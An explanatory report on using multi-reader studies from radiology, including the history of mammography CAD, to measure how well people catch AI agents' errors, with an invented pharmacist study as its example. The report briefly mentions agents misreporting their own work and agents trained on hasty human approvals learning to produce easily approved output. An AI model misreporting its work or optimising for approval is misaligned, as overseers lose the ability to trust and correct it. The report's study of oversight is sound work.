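# Multi-Reader Studies for Evaluating Teams of People and AI Agents on High-Stakes Tasks

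## What a reader study is and how it applies to people checking AI agents

A multi-reader study is an experiment in which several professionals judge the same set of cases, usually once with a machine's help and once without it. The researchers already know the right answers. Radiologists developed the method to find out whether a new scanner or program improves the judgments of the doctors who use it. They call the participants readers because a radiologist "reads" an image. The same design can measure whether a person catches the mistakes of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps. Companies and hospitals now give work to such agents and rely on people to check the results. Radiologists have run multi-reader studies for three decades. One long disappointment was computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on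 medical images, which did better in these studies than in clinics.

A reader study collects the judgments people make, rather than their opinions of the program they use. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, by Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) (2023), contrasts it with a questionnaire on whether clinicians like a program, since that may have little to do with how well they diagnose.

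### A reader study of stroke scans

*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial program that marks possible strokes on a type of MRI brain scan. The study used 250 scans from one South Korean hospital. Of these, 170 showed a stroke, including 130 that the researchers had picked because the damage was very small or only a few hours old. The other 80 came from patients whose symptoms had passed and left no visible damage. Four doctors in training and a neuroradiologist with four years' experience each read every scan twice, once with the program's marks and once without, in random order and with four weeks between sessions so that their memories of the scans would fade. Statisticians call this a fully crossed design because every reader judges every case under every condition.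 For each scan, the reader answered yes or no and gave a confidence score from 0 (definitely no stroke) to 4 (definitely a stroke).

A separate panel of a stroke neurologist and two senior neuroradiologists determined the right answers. The panel had the clinical records, the original reports and a second scan from within the following week, on which a real stroke shows typical changes. Answers established independently like this are called the reference standard. The readers had none of that material, not even the patient's symptoms, so their task was harder than ordinary hospital work.

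The table gives the results as counts for an average reader, rounded to whole scans. The last row shows the program's marks with no human involved.

| | Strokes caught (of 170) | Strokes missed | Clear scans passed (of 80) | Clear scans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers alone | 127 | 43 | 71 | 9 |
| Readers with the program | 154 | 16 | 67 | 13 |
| Program alone | 160 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

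The catch rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of faulty cases in which the reader finds the fault. Here it rose from 75% (127 of 170) to 91%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reader wrongly flags, and it rose from 11% (9 of 80) to 16%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity. The last row is the deference baseline, the score a team would get if the human accepted everything the machine said. Readers who did that would have caught six more strokes than the aided readers did, but they would have raised 40 false alarms instead of 13.

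A reader who calls a stroke on slight suspicion catches more strokes but also raises more false alarms, so a change like the one in the table could mean only that the program made readers quicker to call a stroke. The confidence scores help to check this. An analyst first counts only scans with a score of 4 as "stroke" and works out both rates, then does the same for scores of 3 and 4, and so on down the scale. Each cut-off gives one pair of rates. Plotting the pairs with the false-alarm rate along the bottom and the catch rate up the side gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Pure guessing gives the diagonal, and a perfect reader's curve runs up the left edge and along the top.

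The area under this curve, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. It also has a plain meaning. Pair each of the 170 stroke scans with each of the 80 clear ones, which makes 13,600 pairs, and count the share of pairs in which the stroke scan has the higher score, with half a point for a tie. With scores x for the m faulty cases and y for the n sound ones:

AUC = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 1(xᵢ > yⱼ) + ½ · 1(xᵢ = yⱼ) ]

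where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In the stroke study the AUC went from 0.85 to 0.93, so the readers had become better at telling the two kinds of scan apart and not merely quicker to raise an alarm. The yes-or-no answers alone allow a cruder calculation. They give a single point on the graph, and straight lines from that point to the ends of the diagonal enclose an area of (catch rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)/2. That comes to 0.82 for the readers alone, 0.87 with the program and 0.72 for the program alone.

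Petrick and colleagues point out that none of these measures depends on how common faulty cases are. Studies can therefore use enrichment, which means including far more faulty cases than real work would bring. Dang, Chazard and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*, used a set with over 20% cancers, while ordinary screening finds 7 or 8 per thousand women. The choice of faulty cases matters a great deal, though. The hospital's own radiology reports had caught 98.4% of the strokes among all 3,986 patients from whom Jeong and colleagues drew their sample, but 80.1% on the harder scans selected for the study. A catch rate therefore depends on both the people and the set of cases, and the difference between two conditions on the same cases is usually safer to quote than either figure alone.

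### Why one expert or a handful of cases is not enough

The program's measured benefit depended on who was reading the scans. The neuroradiologist's catch rate rose from 63% to 95% with the program, while a first-year radiology resident's rose by 6.5 points. A neurology resident's rose by 8 points, but that resident also flagged 41% of the clear scans, up from 27.5%. Testing only one of these readers would have led to a different conclusion about the program depending on which one was chosen. Dang and colleagues also found that results varied among twelve radiologists reading mammograms. The average AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.773 with the software, but two of the twelve did slightly worse, by margins that chance could explain.

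A study with many experts and few cases has the same weakness, which is easier to overlook because the number of participants looks impressive. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In some tasks the agent delivered code with a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. The rate was 8% on one task and 75% on another. With only six tasks, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers wrote. Recruiting 3,600 people would give very precise rates for those six tasks, but we would still know almost nothing about the rate on a seventh.

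Judgments in such studies are clustered, as Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues explain in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (2014), a review of 51 reader studies. Most readers tend to miss a small lesion, and a strong reader tends to do well on most cases. The 2,500 readings in the stroke study are therefore far from independent, and an analysis that treats them as independent will report too narrow a margin of error. Because of this clustering, after one radiologist has read 20 cases, having a second radiologist read the same 20 adds more information than having the first read 20 more.

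A multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study accounts for variation among both readers and cases. Its analysis treats the readers as a sample of everyone who might use the program, and the cases as a sample of all that might come up. Petrick and colleagues add that both samples must resemble those populations, and that no statistical method can make them do so afterwards. The stroke study is modest evidence by this standard because four of its five readers were trainees and the scans came from a single hospital. One author also works for the program's maker.

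### Why human oversight of agents needs measuring

Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems and found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the summer of 2025, specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to work out what such oversight should involve. The seminar's working group on evaluation suggested, among other things, measuring how AI systems perform with and without oversight, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

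*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the framework that grew out of the meeting. It defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. It separates a task layer, such as emergency doctors using a program that flags bleeding on head scans, from an oversight layer, such as a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses. One person can work in both. The paper treats monitoring as a signal detection problem in which the overseer has to notice the signs of a fault, interpret them correctly and decide when they justify stepping in. Catch rates and false-alarm rates are the standard measures for such problems.

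Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails. In error detection, the person recognises bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person and machine together outperform either alone. A reader study measures error detection directly, and can also test for synergy if it includes an unaided condition and the deference baseline. By the crude area measure above, the stroke readers with the program showed synergy, scoring 0.87 against 0.82 and 0.72 for the two comparisons.

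Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that present arrangements can reach even the lower levels. An overseer who must approve one step after another eventually stops paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent produces reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and its summary is no substitute because agents sometimes misreport their own work. The overseer also stops practising the underlying task and loses the skill needed to check it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". If developers then train agents on the approvals of tired people, they reward output that is easy to approve without careful checking.

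In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, the position paper argues that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while the plan is already running. The paper accepts that better logs and explanations would help, but argues that reading them takes attention that overseers are already running short of. Part of its evidence comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so the size of the effect on people who supervise agents remains an open question. One remedy it proposes is for an organisation to plant known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's output and see whether the overseer notices them. In experiments these are called seeded errors, which researchers place or select on purpose and whose location they know.

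The direct evidence is still limited, but it gives little reason to trust people's own impressions of how well they check an agent's work. When participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people checked an agent's record of its steps and missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, so confidence and speed are poor substitutes for a measured catch rate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the field because most work on oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

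### From scans to an agent's work

The rest of this report uses an invented study as its example. Twelve hospital pharmacists look for dangerous medication problems in 120 patient files. They judge each file once from the records alone and once by checking a list of problems drafted by an AI agent. In 40 of the files, the draft omits a real hazard, such as a dose far too high for a patient with failing kidneys. In the other 80, the draft omits nothing, and those files are used to measure how often the pharmacists raise false alarms.

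| Radiology | Oversight of an agent | Invented pharmacist study |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Reviewer | Pharmacist |
| Image | The agent's work product and its record of steps | Drafted list, with the patient file behind it |
| CAD mark | A claim the agent makes | A problem on the list |
| Lesion without a mark | An error or hazard the agent does not mention | One of the 40 hidden hazards |
| Reading without and with CAD | Working without and with the agent | Records alone; checking the draft |

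Reader studies don't fit perfectly when people are checking AI agents. A scan stays the same while the radiologist looks at it, but a reviewer can usually question an agent, ask for changes and get new output. Participants in the coding study did all of this, so two people who started from the same task could end up looking at different code. Researchers can freeze the agent's work so that everyone reviews the same case, but then reviewers can't check the work by questioning the agent, as they normally could. Or researchers can leave the agent running and accept that each reviewer partly creates the case.

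An agent can also take different steps and make a different mistake each time it gets the same request, because language models generate text partly at random. Radiology has a mild version of this problem, and Petrick and colleagues describe studies that image the same patient again to check whether the software's output stays consistent. A single saved run is only one sample of what an agent might have produced.

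Developers often update the models behind their agents, and an update may remove familiar mistakes and introduce others that are harder to spot. The pharmacists' results would apply to a new version only to the extent that its errors resembled the 40 in the study. FDA staff have likewise had to ask when a change to a medical algorithm calls for a new review, and in 2023 the agency published draft guidance under which makers describe planned changes in advance.

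### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, including what it leaves out, instead of checking for oneself. People act on incorrect output, as when the draft warns of a drug interaction that does not apply and the pharmacist stops a medicine the patient needs. They also overlook problems the machine did not flag, as when the draft omits any warning about the kidney patient's dose and the pharmacist moves on to the next file.

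Both forms seem to appear in Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, some of whom work for the maker of the program they tested. Thirteen US physicians read 750 images with and without it. Overall the program helped a great deal, lifting the catch rate from 54% to 89% and lowering false alarms. But when it missed an abnormality the readers went along with it 70% of the time, and when it raised a false alarm they followed in 76% of cases. (The percentages in that part of the paper do not quite add up, so these are best taken as approximate.)

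The 70% miss rate may overstate how much the program misled the physicians, because they missed 46% of abnormalities without it and may well have missed more of the difficult ones that the program also missed. The 76% false-alarm rate is stronger evidence that it misled them, because they flagged only 19% of the sound images unaided, though images that the program misreads may also be harder for people. Readers do not always defer to the program. The stroke program wrongly marked 40 of the 80 clear scans, but the aided readers flagged only 13 on average, so they must have dismissed at least 27 of those 40 on average.

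Evaluators of agents most need to count automation-induced misses, which are errors or hazards that a reviewer would have caught unaided but misses because of the machine's output. They can't get that number just by recording how often people agreed with a faulty machine, because some of those people would have failed without it. To estimate it, they also need to measure how reviewers do on the same cases without the machine, so the twelve pharmacists judge every file both with and without it.

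## How computer-aided detection passed its reader studies and disappointed in practice

In June 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) program for mammography, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, which analyzed scanned films. The FDA expected radiologists to read the films as usual first, then turn on the program's markers and look again at any marked areas they had passed over. Radiologists call software used this way a second reader. More than nine in ten US mammography facilities eventually used CAD, but the large American field studies found little or no benefit to patients.

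### The evidence behind the approval

The FDA (1998) announced that the program improved radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It also estimated that, of the 20 cancers they missed without the program, radiologists overlooked the signs in about half and the signs looked benign in the other half. The program's markers should help mainly with the overlooked ones. A gain of nearly eight would then mean that the program marked most of those ten cancers and that radiologists acted on almost every useful marker.

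The FDA relied on an advisory panel and on the manufacturer's own studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, an FDA medical officer told the panel that the program could pick out 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review. FDA records show that approval took about six months.

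Much of the early case for CAD was retrospective. Researchers gathered earlier mammograms that radiologists had passed as clear from women newly diagnosed with cancer, then ran the program to see whether it marked the place where the cancer later appeared. In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Burhenne (2000) set out to measure how well CAD identified such missed lesions and whether it made radiologists recall more women for further tests.

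Running the program on old films tests only the program. It can show that a marker would have been on the screen, but not whether a radiologist would have acted on it. People easily overlooked this difference. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004) leads with the finding that CAD marked 71% of the cancers that two readers had missed, which is a count of markers rather than of cancers radiologists detected. R2 later tested a new version on data from the original approval trials, and its executives projected 14,200 extra early detections for every 100,000 cancers, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA*.

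Other early studies did collect radiologists' judgments, and some of the results were a warning sign. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. The set included 31 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a mammogram was judged clear. CAD raised the catch rate for these cancers from 32% (190 of 589 readings) to 42% (248 of 589). But all 19 radiologists recalled more women with CAD, and the false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 24%.

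Very little of that gain has to come from better judgment. Suppose the radiologists had worked without CAD but recalled, at random, one in twelve of the readings they had passed. They would have raised about as many extra false alarms as they did with CAD and caught about 34 extra cancers by luck, compared with 58 with CAD. The crude area measure that combines the detection and false-alarm rates rises only from 0.58 to 0.59 with CAD. A reader who recalls the next most suspicious films does better than one who picks at random, so CAD may only have made radiologists more willing to recall here.

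### Payment and adoption

Adoption rose quickly after Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, began paying for CAD in 2001. Yee's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* reports that use grew from 3.6% that year to 60.5% in 2006. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, who led several of the field studies, told Yee that radiologists also had a legitimate fear of missing cancers. According to UCLA Health, more than 92% of US imaging facilities used CAD by 2016, at a cost of over $400 million a year, and Medicare did not stop paying for it until 2018. Critics had begun publishing unfavorable results eleven years earlier.

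### What happened in American clinics

Fenton and colleagues published the first of these large studies in 2007, and the trade publication AuntMinnie covered the dispute that followed in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. The researchers had records for 222,135 women screened at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002, and they used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with cancer within a year of a mammogram. Seven facilities adopted the ImageChecker during that time, so the team could compare screening at those facilities before and after.

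After adoption, the false-alarm rate at the seven facilities rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The catch rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists found about as many cancers per 1,000 mammograms as before (4.20 versus 4.15), but a larger share were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, some of which never become dangerous. The researchers estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer found.

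They also reported a lower AUC with CAD (0.871) than without it (0.919). This drop became the study's best-known result, but it is less well supported than the rise in false alarms because it comes from a statistical model covering all the facilities, including the 36 that never had CAD. At the seven that adopted it, the crude AUC was 0.853 before and 0.856 after, as one would expect if their radiologists had become more willing to recall women but no worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

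Part of the harm seems to have faded. *Computer-aided diagnosis in the era of deep learning* (Chan, Hadjiiski and Samala, 2020) reports that by a 2011 follow-up, the relative rise in recalls had shrunk from about 30% to 6%, and the gain in catch rate had shrunk from 4.5% to 1.8%. The review is the fullest defense of CAD, and its first author, Heang-Ping Chan, built one of the first CAD systems in the 1980s.

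In 2013 Fenton's group studied Medicare records of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89, who had 409,459 mammograms. Yee reports that women screened at sites with CAD had 17% higher odds of a DCIS diagnosis and no difference in invasive cancer. They also had 28% higher odds of a further diagnostic mammogram and 10% higher odds of a biopsy. In CAD's favor, the odds of a stage I cancer were 6% higher and the odds of a more advanced cancer were 8% lower, a shift toward early stages that a useful warning system should produce. Fenton worried that treating DCIS might not benefit a woman of 80.

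Defenders could still object that these studies caught radiologists while they were learning to use CAD, or that they dealt mostly with old film mammograms. Constance Lehman of the University of Washington and colleagues met both objections in 2015. They used only digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without. The catch rate was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and the false-alarm rate was 8.4% against 8.6%. Both groups had 4.1 cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD changed nothing. (Chan and colleagues describe this study as showing 4.5% more recalls with CAD, but its own figures show slightly fewer, 8.7 per 100 mammograms against 9.1.)

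More worryingly, the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD caught 89.6% of cancers without it and 83.3% with it. After adjustment for differences between the patients, their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, which makes this the most relevant American evidence on whether CAD causes misses. The result is still fragile, because the interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no effect. These radiologists also typically used CAD for 93% of their mammograms, so the unaided group probably contains only about 230 cancers. Lehman's team itself advised caution about the result.

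### Why the British trial came out better

Meanwhile, a large randomized British trial, CADET II, had produced a result much more favorable to CAD. Screening programs in many European countries have two people read every mammogram, which raises cancer detection by 4% to 14% but takes twice the staff. In the trial, Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and colleagues tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers.

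*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports results for 31,057 women at three English centers. The researchers randomly assigned the women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a 1:1:28 ratio. Nearly all the useful information comes from the 28,723 women whose films were read both ways. Because both methods were used on the same women, differences between patients could not favor either method.

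Pairs of readers found 199 of the 227 cancers in that group, and single readers with CAD found 198. The pairs recalled 3.4% of women and the single readers with CAD recalled 3.9%. Chan and colleagues point out that most of this difference came from one center, where the rates were 3.8% for pairs and 5.2% for single readers with CAD. The rates were almost identical at the other two centers. Gilbert told AuntMinnie (2008) that facilities using CAD should keep the recall rate down by adding arbitration, in which a further reader settles doubtful recalls.

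The two procedures found almost the same number of cancers, but in partly different women. Of the 227 cancers that at least one procedure found, double reading found 29 that the reader with CAD missed, and the reader with CAD found 28 that double reading missed, so both must have found the other 170. The trial's catch rates of about 87% are too high because the total leaves out interval cancers, which both procedures missed and on which the researchers did not yet have full data.

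CADET II had no group in which one person read the films without CAD. It compared CAD with a second human reader, whereas Fenton and Lehman compared it with no help, so both sets of results can be right. A second reader adds something, and CAD did as well as a second reader, so one can argue indirectly that CAD must have added something too. That is reasonable, but it assumes that without the markers, the trial's single readers would have performed like ordinary single readers, which nobody measured.

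Chan and colleagues cite a study by Matthew Gromet at one American center, where the first of two readers caught 81.4% of cancers, the pair caught 88%, and a single reader with CAD caught 90.4%. The recall rates were 10.2%, 11.9% and 10.6%, respectively. But the double reading took place before the center adopted CAD. A first reader who knows that a colleague will look at the same films may also be less thorough than one working alone, which would make CAD look better by comparison. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, reviewed the research on this question and rated only CADET II as even moderate quality.

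The table sets the comparisons side by side.

| Setting | Compared with | Catch rate, comparison → CAD | False-alarm rate, comparison → CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 radiologists, test set with 31 interval cancers | Same radiologists without CAD | 32% → 42% | 17% → 24% |
| Seven US facilities, film, to 2002 | Same facilities before adoption | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% |
| 66 US facilities, digital, 2003–2009 | Mammograms read without CAD | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% |
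| 107 of those radiologists who worked both ways | Their own readings without CAD | 89.6% → 83.3% | 10.4% → 9.3% |
| Three English centers, film | Two readers | 87.7% → 87.2% | 2.6% → 3.1% |

### Weighing the explanations

The simplest explanation is the number of false markers. Lehman's team considered an optimistic case in which CAD helps radiologists find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women. The radiologists would have to examine and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false markers for that one useful one. This explanation fits the early years, when recalls and biopsies jumped, but not the later data, in which radiologists using CAD raised no more false alarms than those without it. By then they had presumably learned to disregard most of the markers, which is also dangerous.

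The medical physicist Robert Nishikawa, who worked on CAD for many years, thinks that radiologists also disregarded correct markers. He told Radiology Today that if facilities reviewed the cancers they had missed, they would almost certainly find some that the computer had marked and the radiologist had ignored. He recommended such audits as feedback, since radiologists rarely learn that a marker they dismissed was right, and he also wanted a better interface.

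The 19-radiologist study supports his view. CAD marked the cancer in 16 of the 31 cancer cases, so across all 19 radiologists there were 304 readings with a correct marker. The radiologists caught only 248 cancers with CAD, so they must have dismissed a correct marker at least 56 times, or 18% of the time, and more often if any of the 248 were cancers CAD had missed. They had reason to doubt the markers, because CAD had also marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases. A radiologist who recalled every marked patient would have recalled 82% of the patients without cancer.

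Chan and colleagues put most of the blame on misuse. They argue that a radiologist who reads the films fully, keeps every finding from that reading and only then consults the markers can add cancers to the list but can't lose any. If the catch rate falls, somebody must have departed from this procedure, for instance by looking at the markers first to save time, or by dropping a suspicion because the computer had not marked the spot. Fenton's group had noted in 2011 that some community radiologists may drop suspicions for this reason. But the catch rate could also fall when everyone follows the procedure exactly, because people who know that a second check is coming may read less carefully the first time. Chan and colleagues mention this worry when they discuss studies that recorded decisions before and after the markers appeared.

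Lehman's results for 107 radiologists suggest overreliance on CAD, as does an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to flag visible lesions when CAD had left them unmarked. But a larger reader study of digital mammograms found that the markers had no influence in either direction. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody had systematically studied how radiologists used CAD in daily work. A later section describes experiments with deliberately wrong markers, which provide more direct evidence. Whether or not overreliance counts as misuse, an oversight study should measure a tool's results under the conditions in which busy professionals predictably use it.

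In 2022, Joann Elmore of UCLA and Christoph Lee of the University of Washington blamed the reader studies. Lee explained in UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* that a typical set of 240 mammograms might include 100 cancers, compared with about five per 1,000 in real screening. Participants know that the test set has a higher share of cancers and that researchers are testing them alongside a machine, so they look harder for cancer than they would at work.

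Enrichment also makes each marker more likely to lead to a cancer. Suppose the program places 2.8 markers on each case, as it did in the 19-radiologist study. Lee's set of 240 cases would then have 672 markers for 100 cancers, so about one marker in seven could lead to a cancer. In 240 ordinary screening mammograms, the same 672 markers would accompany a single cancer. A radiologist could sensibly take every marker seriously in the first setting and hardly glance at them in the second. This makes the explanation plausible, but the CAD studies never tested it directly, because nobody had the same radiologists read the same films in both settings.

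Confounding weakens all the American field studies. Facilities that bought CAD differed from those that didn't. Lehman's team could not rule out that radiologists used CAD for harder cases, and the women in their two groups differed in ethnic background and in how recently they had last had a mammogram. In a commentary quoted by Claire Pillar, Fenton suggested that digital imaging may have improved radiologists' work so much that it hid any effect of CAD. Cancer is also so rare in screening that the 2007 team estimated that properly measuring a change in catch rate would take about 750,000 mammograms, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. Chan and colleagues cite a review that found an average of 4% more cancers detected and 10% more recalls, with the gain in detection ranging from zero to 19% across studies. But confounding would have had to be severe to hide a rise from 80 to 88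 in the number of cancers caught per 100 across several hundred thousand women.

The best-supported explanation is that the early studies tested something narrower than what hospitals and insurers cared about. They showed that the program could mark cancers people had missed, and that test readers caught more cancers when they also recalled more women. Two other explanations also have good support, that false marks burdened readers and that readers dismissed correct marks. Overreliance on the program and differences between how readers behave in the laboratory and in the clinic probably contributed too, but the CAD studies can't show how much.

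Elmore and Lee drew lessons mostly for regulators and insurers. In AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?*, they propose that insurers pay for a new tool only while its makers keep gathering evidence on patients' outcomes. They also warn that a program's output probably does harm if doctors see it before forming their own opinion. People who design studies of agent oversight can act on the same history before anyone buys the tool. In the invented pharmacist study, that would mean the following.

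| Explanation for CAD's disappointment | What to do in an oversight study |
|---|---|
| Early studies counted markers instead of decisions | Score what the pharmacist finally decides about each file, and never the agent's list alone. |
| Too many false markers | Report false alarms and checking time next to every catch rate. |
| Readers ignored correct markers | Record which hazards the agent listed and which of those the pharmacist dismissed. |
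| Readers leaned on the markers | Include files in which the agent omits a real hazard, and let pharmacists work through the draft as they would on a busy day. |
| Test sets held far too many cancers | Treat the catch rate from an enriched set as a comparison between conditions, and don't use it to forecast performance on the ward. |
| Readers behaved differently in the laboratory | Plan a check during ordinary work before the hospital relies on the result. |
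| Comparison with the wrong alternative | Include whatever the agent would replace, such as a second pharmacist, as well as one pharmacist working alone. |
| Confounding in the field studies | Have the same pharmacists judge the same files both ways, in random order, before adoption makes unaided work rare. |

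## Choosing the comparison and the measures of success

A manager who asks whether pharmacists can oversee the hospital's agent may have several questions in mind. Each requires its own study conditions, and a study designed for one usually can't answer the others.

| Question | What to compare | In the pharmacist study |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent help the person? | Reviewer with the agent, and reviewer alone | Checking the draft, and working from the records alone |
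| Does the person's checking help? | Reviewer with the agent, and the agent's output left as it is | Checking the draft, and the draft scored unchanged |
| Is one way of showing the agent's work better than another? | The same output in two displays | The draft with and without links to the lab results |
| Can the agent replace a colleague? | One reviewer with the agent, and two reviewers without it | One pharmacist with the draft, and two pharmacists without it |

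The contrast between the American and British CAD studies showed how much the choice of comparison matters. For oversight, the most important comparison is between the team and the agent alone, because it measures what the person contributes.

### The deference baseline

Researchers can calculate the deference baseline, the score for accepting everything the agent produced, without participants by scoring the agent's saved output against the reference standard. In the pharmacist study, someone who accepted every draft would miss all 40 hidden hazards and raise no false alarms in the other 80 files, getting 80 of the 120 files (67%) right. If the pharmacists caught half of the hidden hazards and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound files, they would get 20 + 76 = 96 files (80%) right and beat the baseline by 13 percentage points.

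More generally, let a be the share of cases the agent gets right, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and s the share of its correct outputs that reviewers spoil by wrongly overruling them. Then

team accuracy − agent accuracy = (1 − a)c − as

and the team beats the baseline only if c/s is greater than a/(1 − a). With an agent that is right two times in three, reviewers have to correct errors at more than twice the rate at which they spoil good work. With an agent that is right 98 times in 100, they need more than 49 times the rate. The same pharmacists, correcting 50% and spoiling 5%, would then score 94% against the agent's 98%. Accuracy counts a missed overdose and a needless phone call as equal mistakes, though, and weighting them by the harm they do can reverse the verdict.

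If a team is only as accurate as the AI alone, the human reviewer adds no accuracy. There may still be other reasons to keep the reviewer, such as having someone accountable for the decision. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians working alone, which also fits the legal requirement for human oversight. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool. But it can't show whether the required human is catching the program's errors, because a physician who copied a good program's answers would also outperform colleagues working alone.

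### What happens when researchers measure all three

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever partner was better on its own (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

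The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the team beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI did, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People sorting bird pictures scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

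The type of task also mattered. Teams did worse than the baseline when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) and may have done better when creating something (g = 0.19, with an interval that includes zero). Approving or rejecting an agent's finished work is closer to choosing among options, so the negative result is probably the better guide to oversight.

However, results differed greatly between the experiments behind this average. The baseline is also slightly too high in small experiments, because the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same 74 papers, points out that most of the designs gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Teamwork was somewhat better in experiments that told participants how their decisions had turned out, but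 this feedback was not randomly assigned across experiments.

### Beating the baseline without checking anything

In an influential early experiment, people working with an AI model did substantially better on two tests than either the model alone or the people unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, addressed scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. The experiment used a design called sandwiching, in which researchers choose tasks that specialists can do but that neither ordinary people nor the model can do reliably alone. The model's ability is thus sandwiched between that of the two groups. Researchers then measure how close ordinary people can get to the specialists' performance with the model's help, using the specialists' answers to score them.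 In this experiment, participants chatted with an unreliable model about exam questions from many subjects (the MMLU test) and about long stories they had no time to read (the QuALITY test).

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found that participants who answered an exam question correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6). Accuracy was highest where they had sent none. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. If a person knows 40% of the answers and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, this strategy scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% without the person checking any of the model's answers. The advantage disappears if the model knows everything the person knows. The transcripts don't prove this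 account, since people also talk longer about questions they find hard, and it can't explain the gain on the stories, which participants knew nothing about beforehand. Still, researchers should check not only whether the team beats the baseline but also what happened in the cases where the model was wrong.

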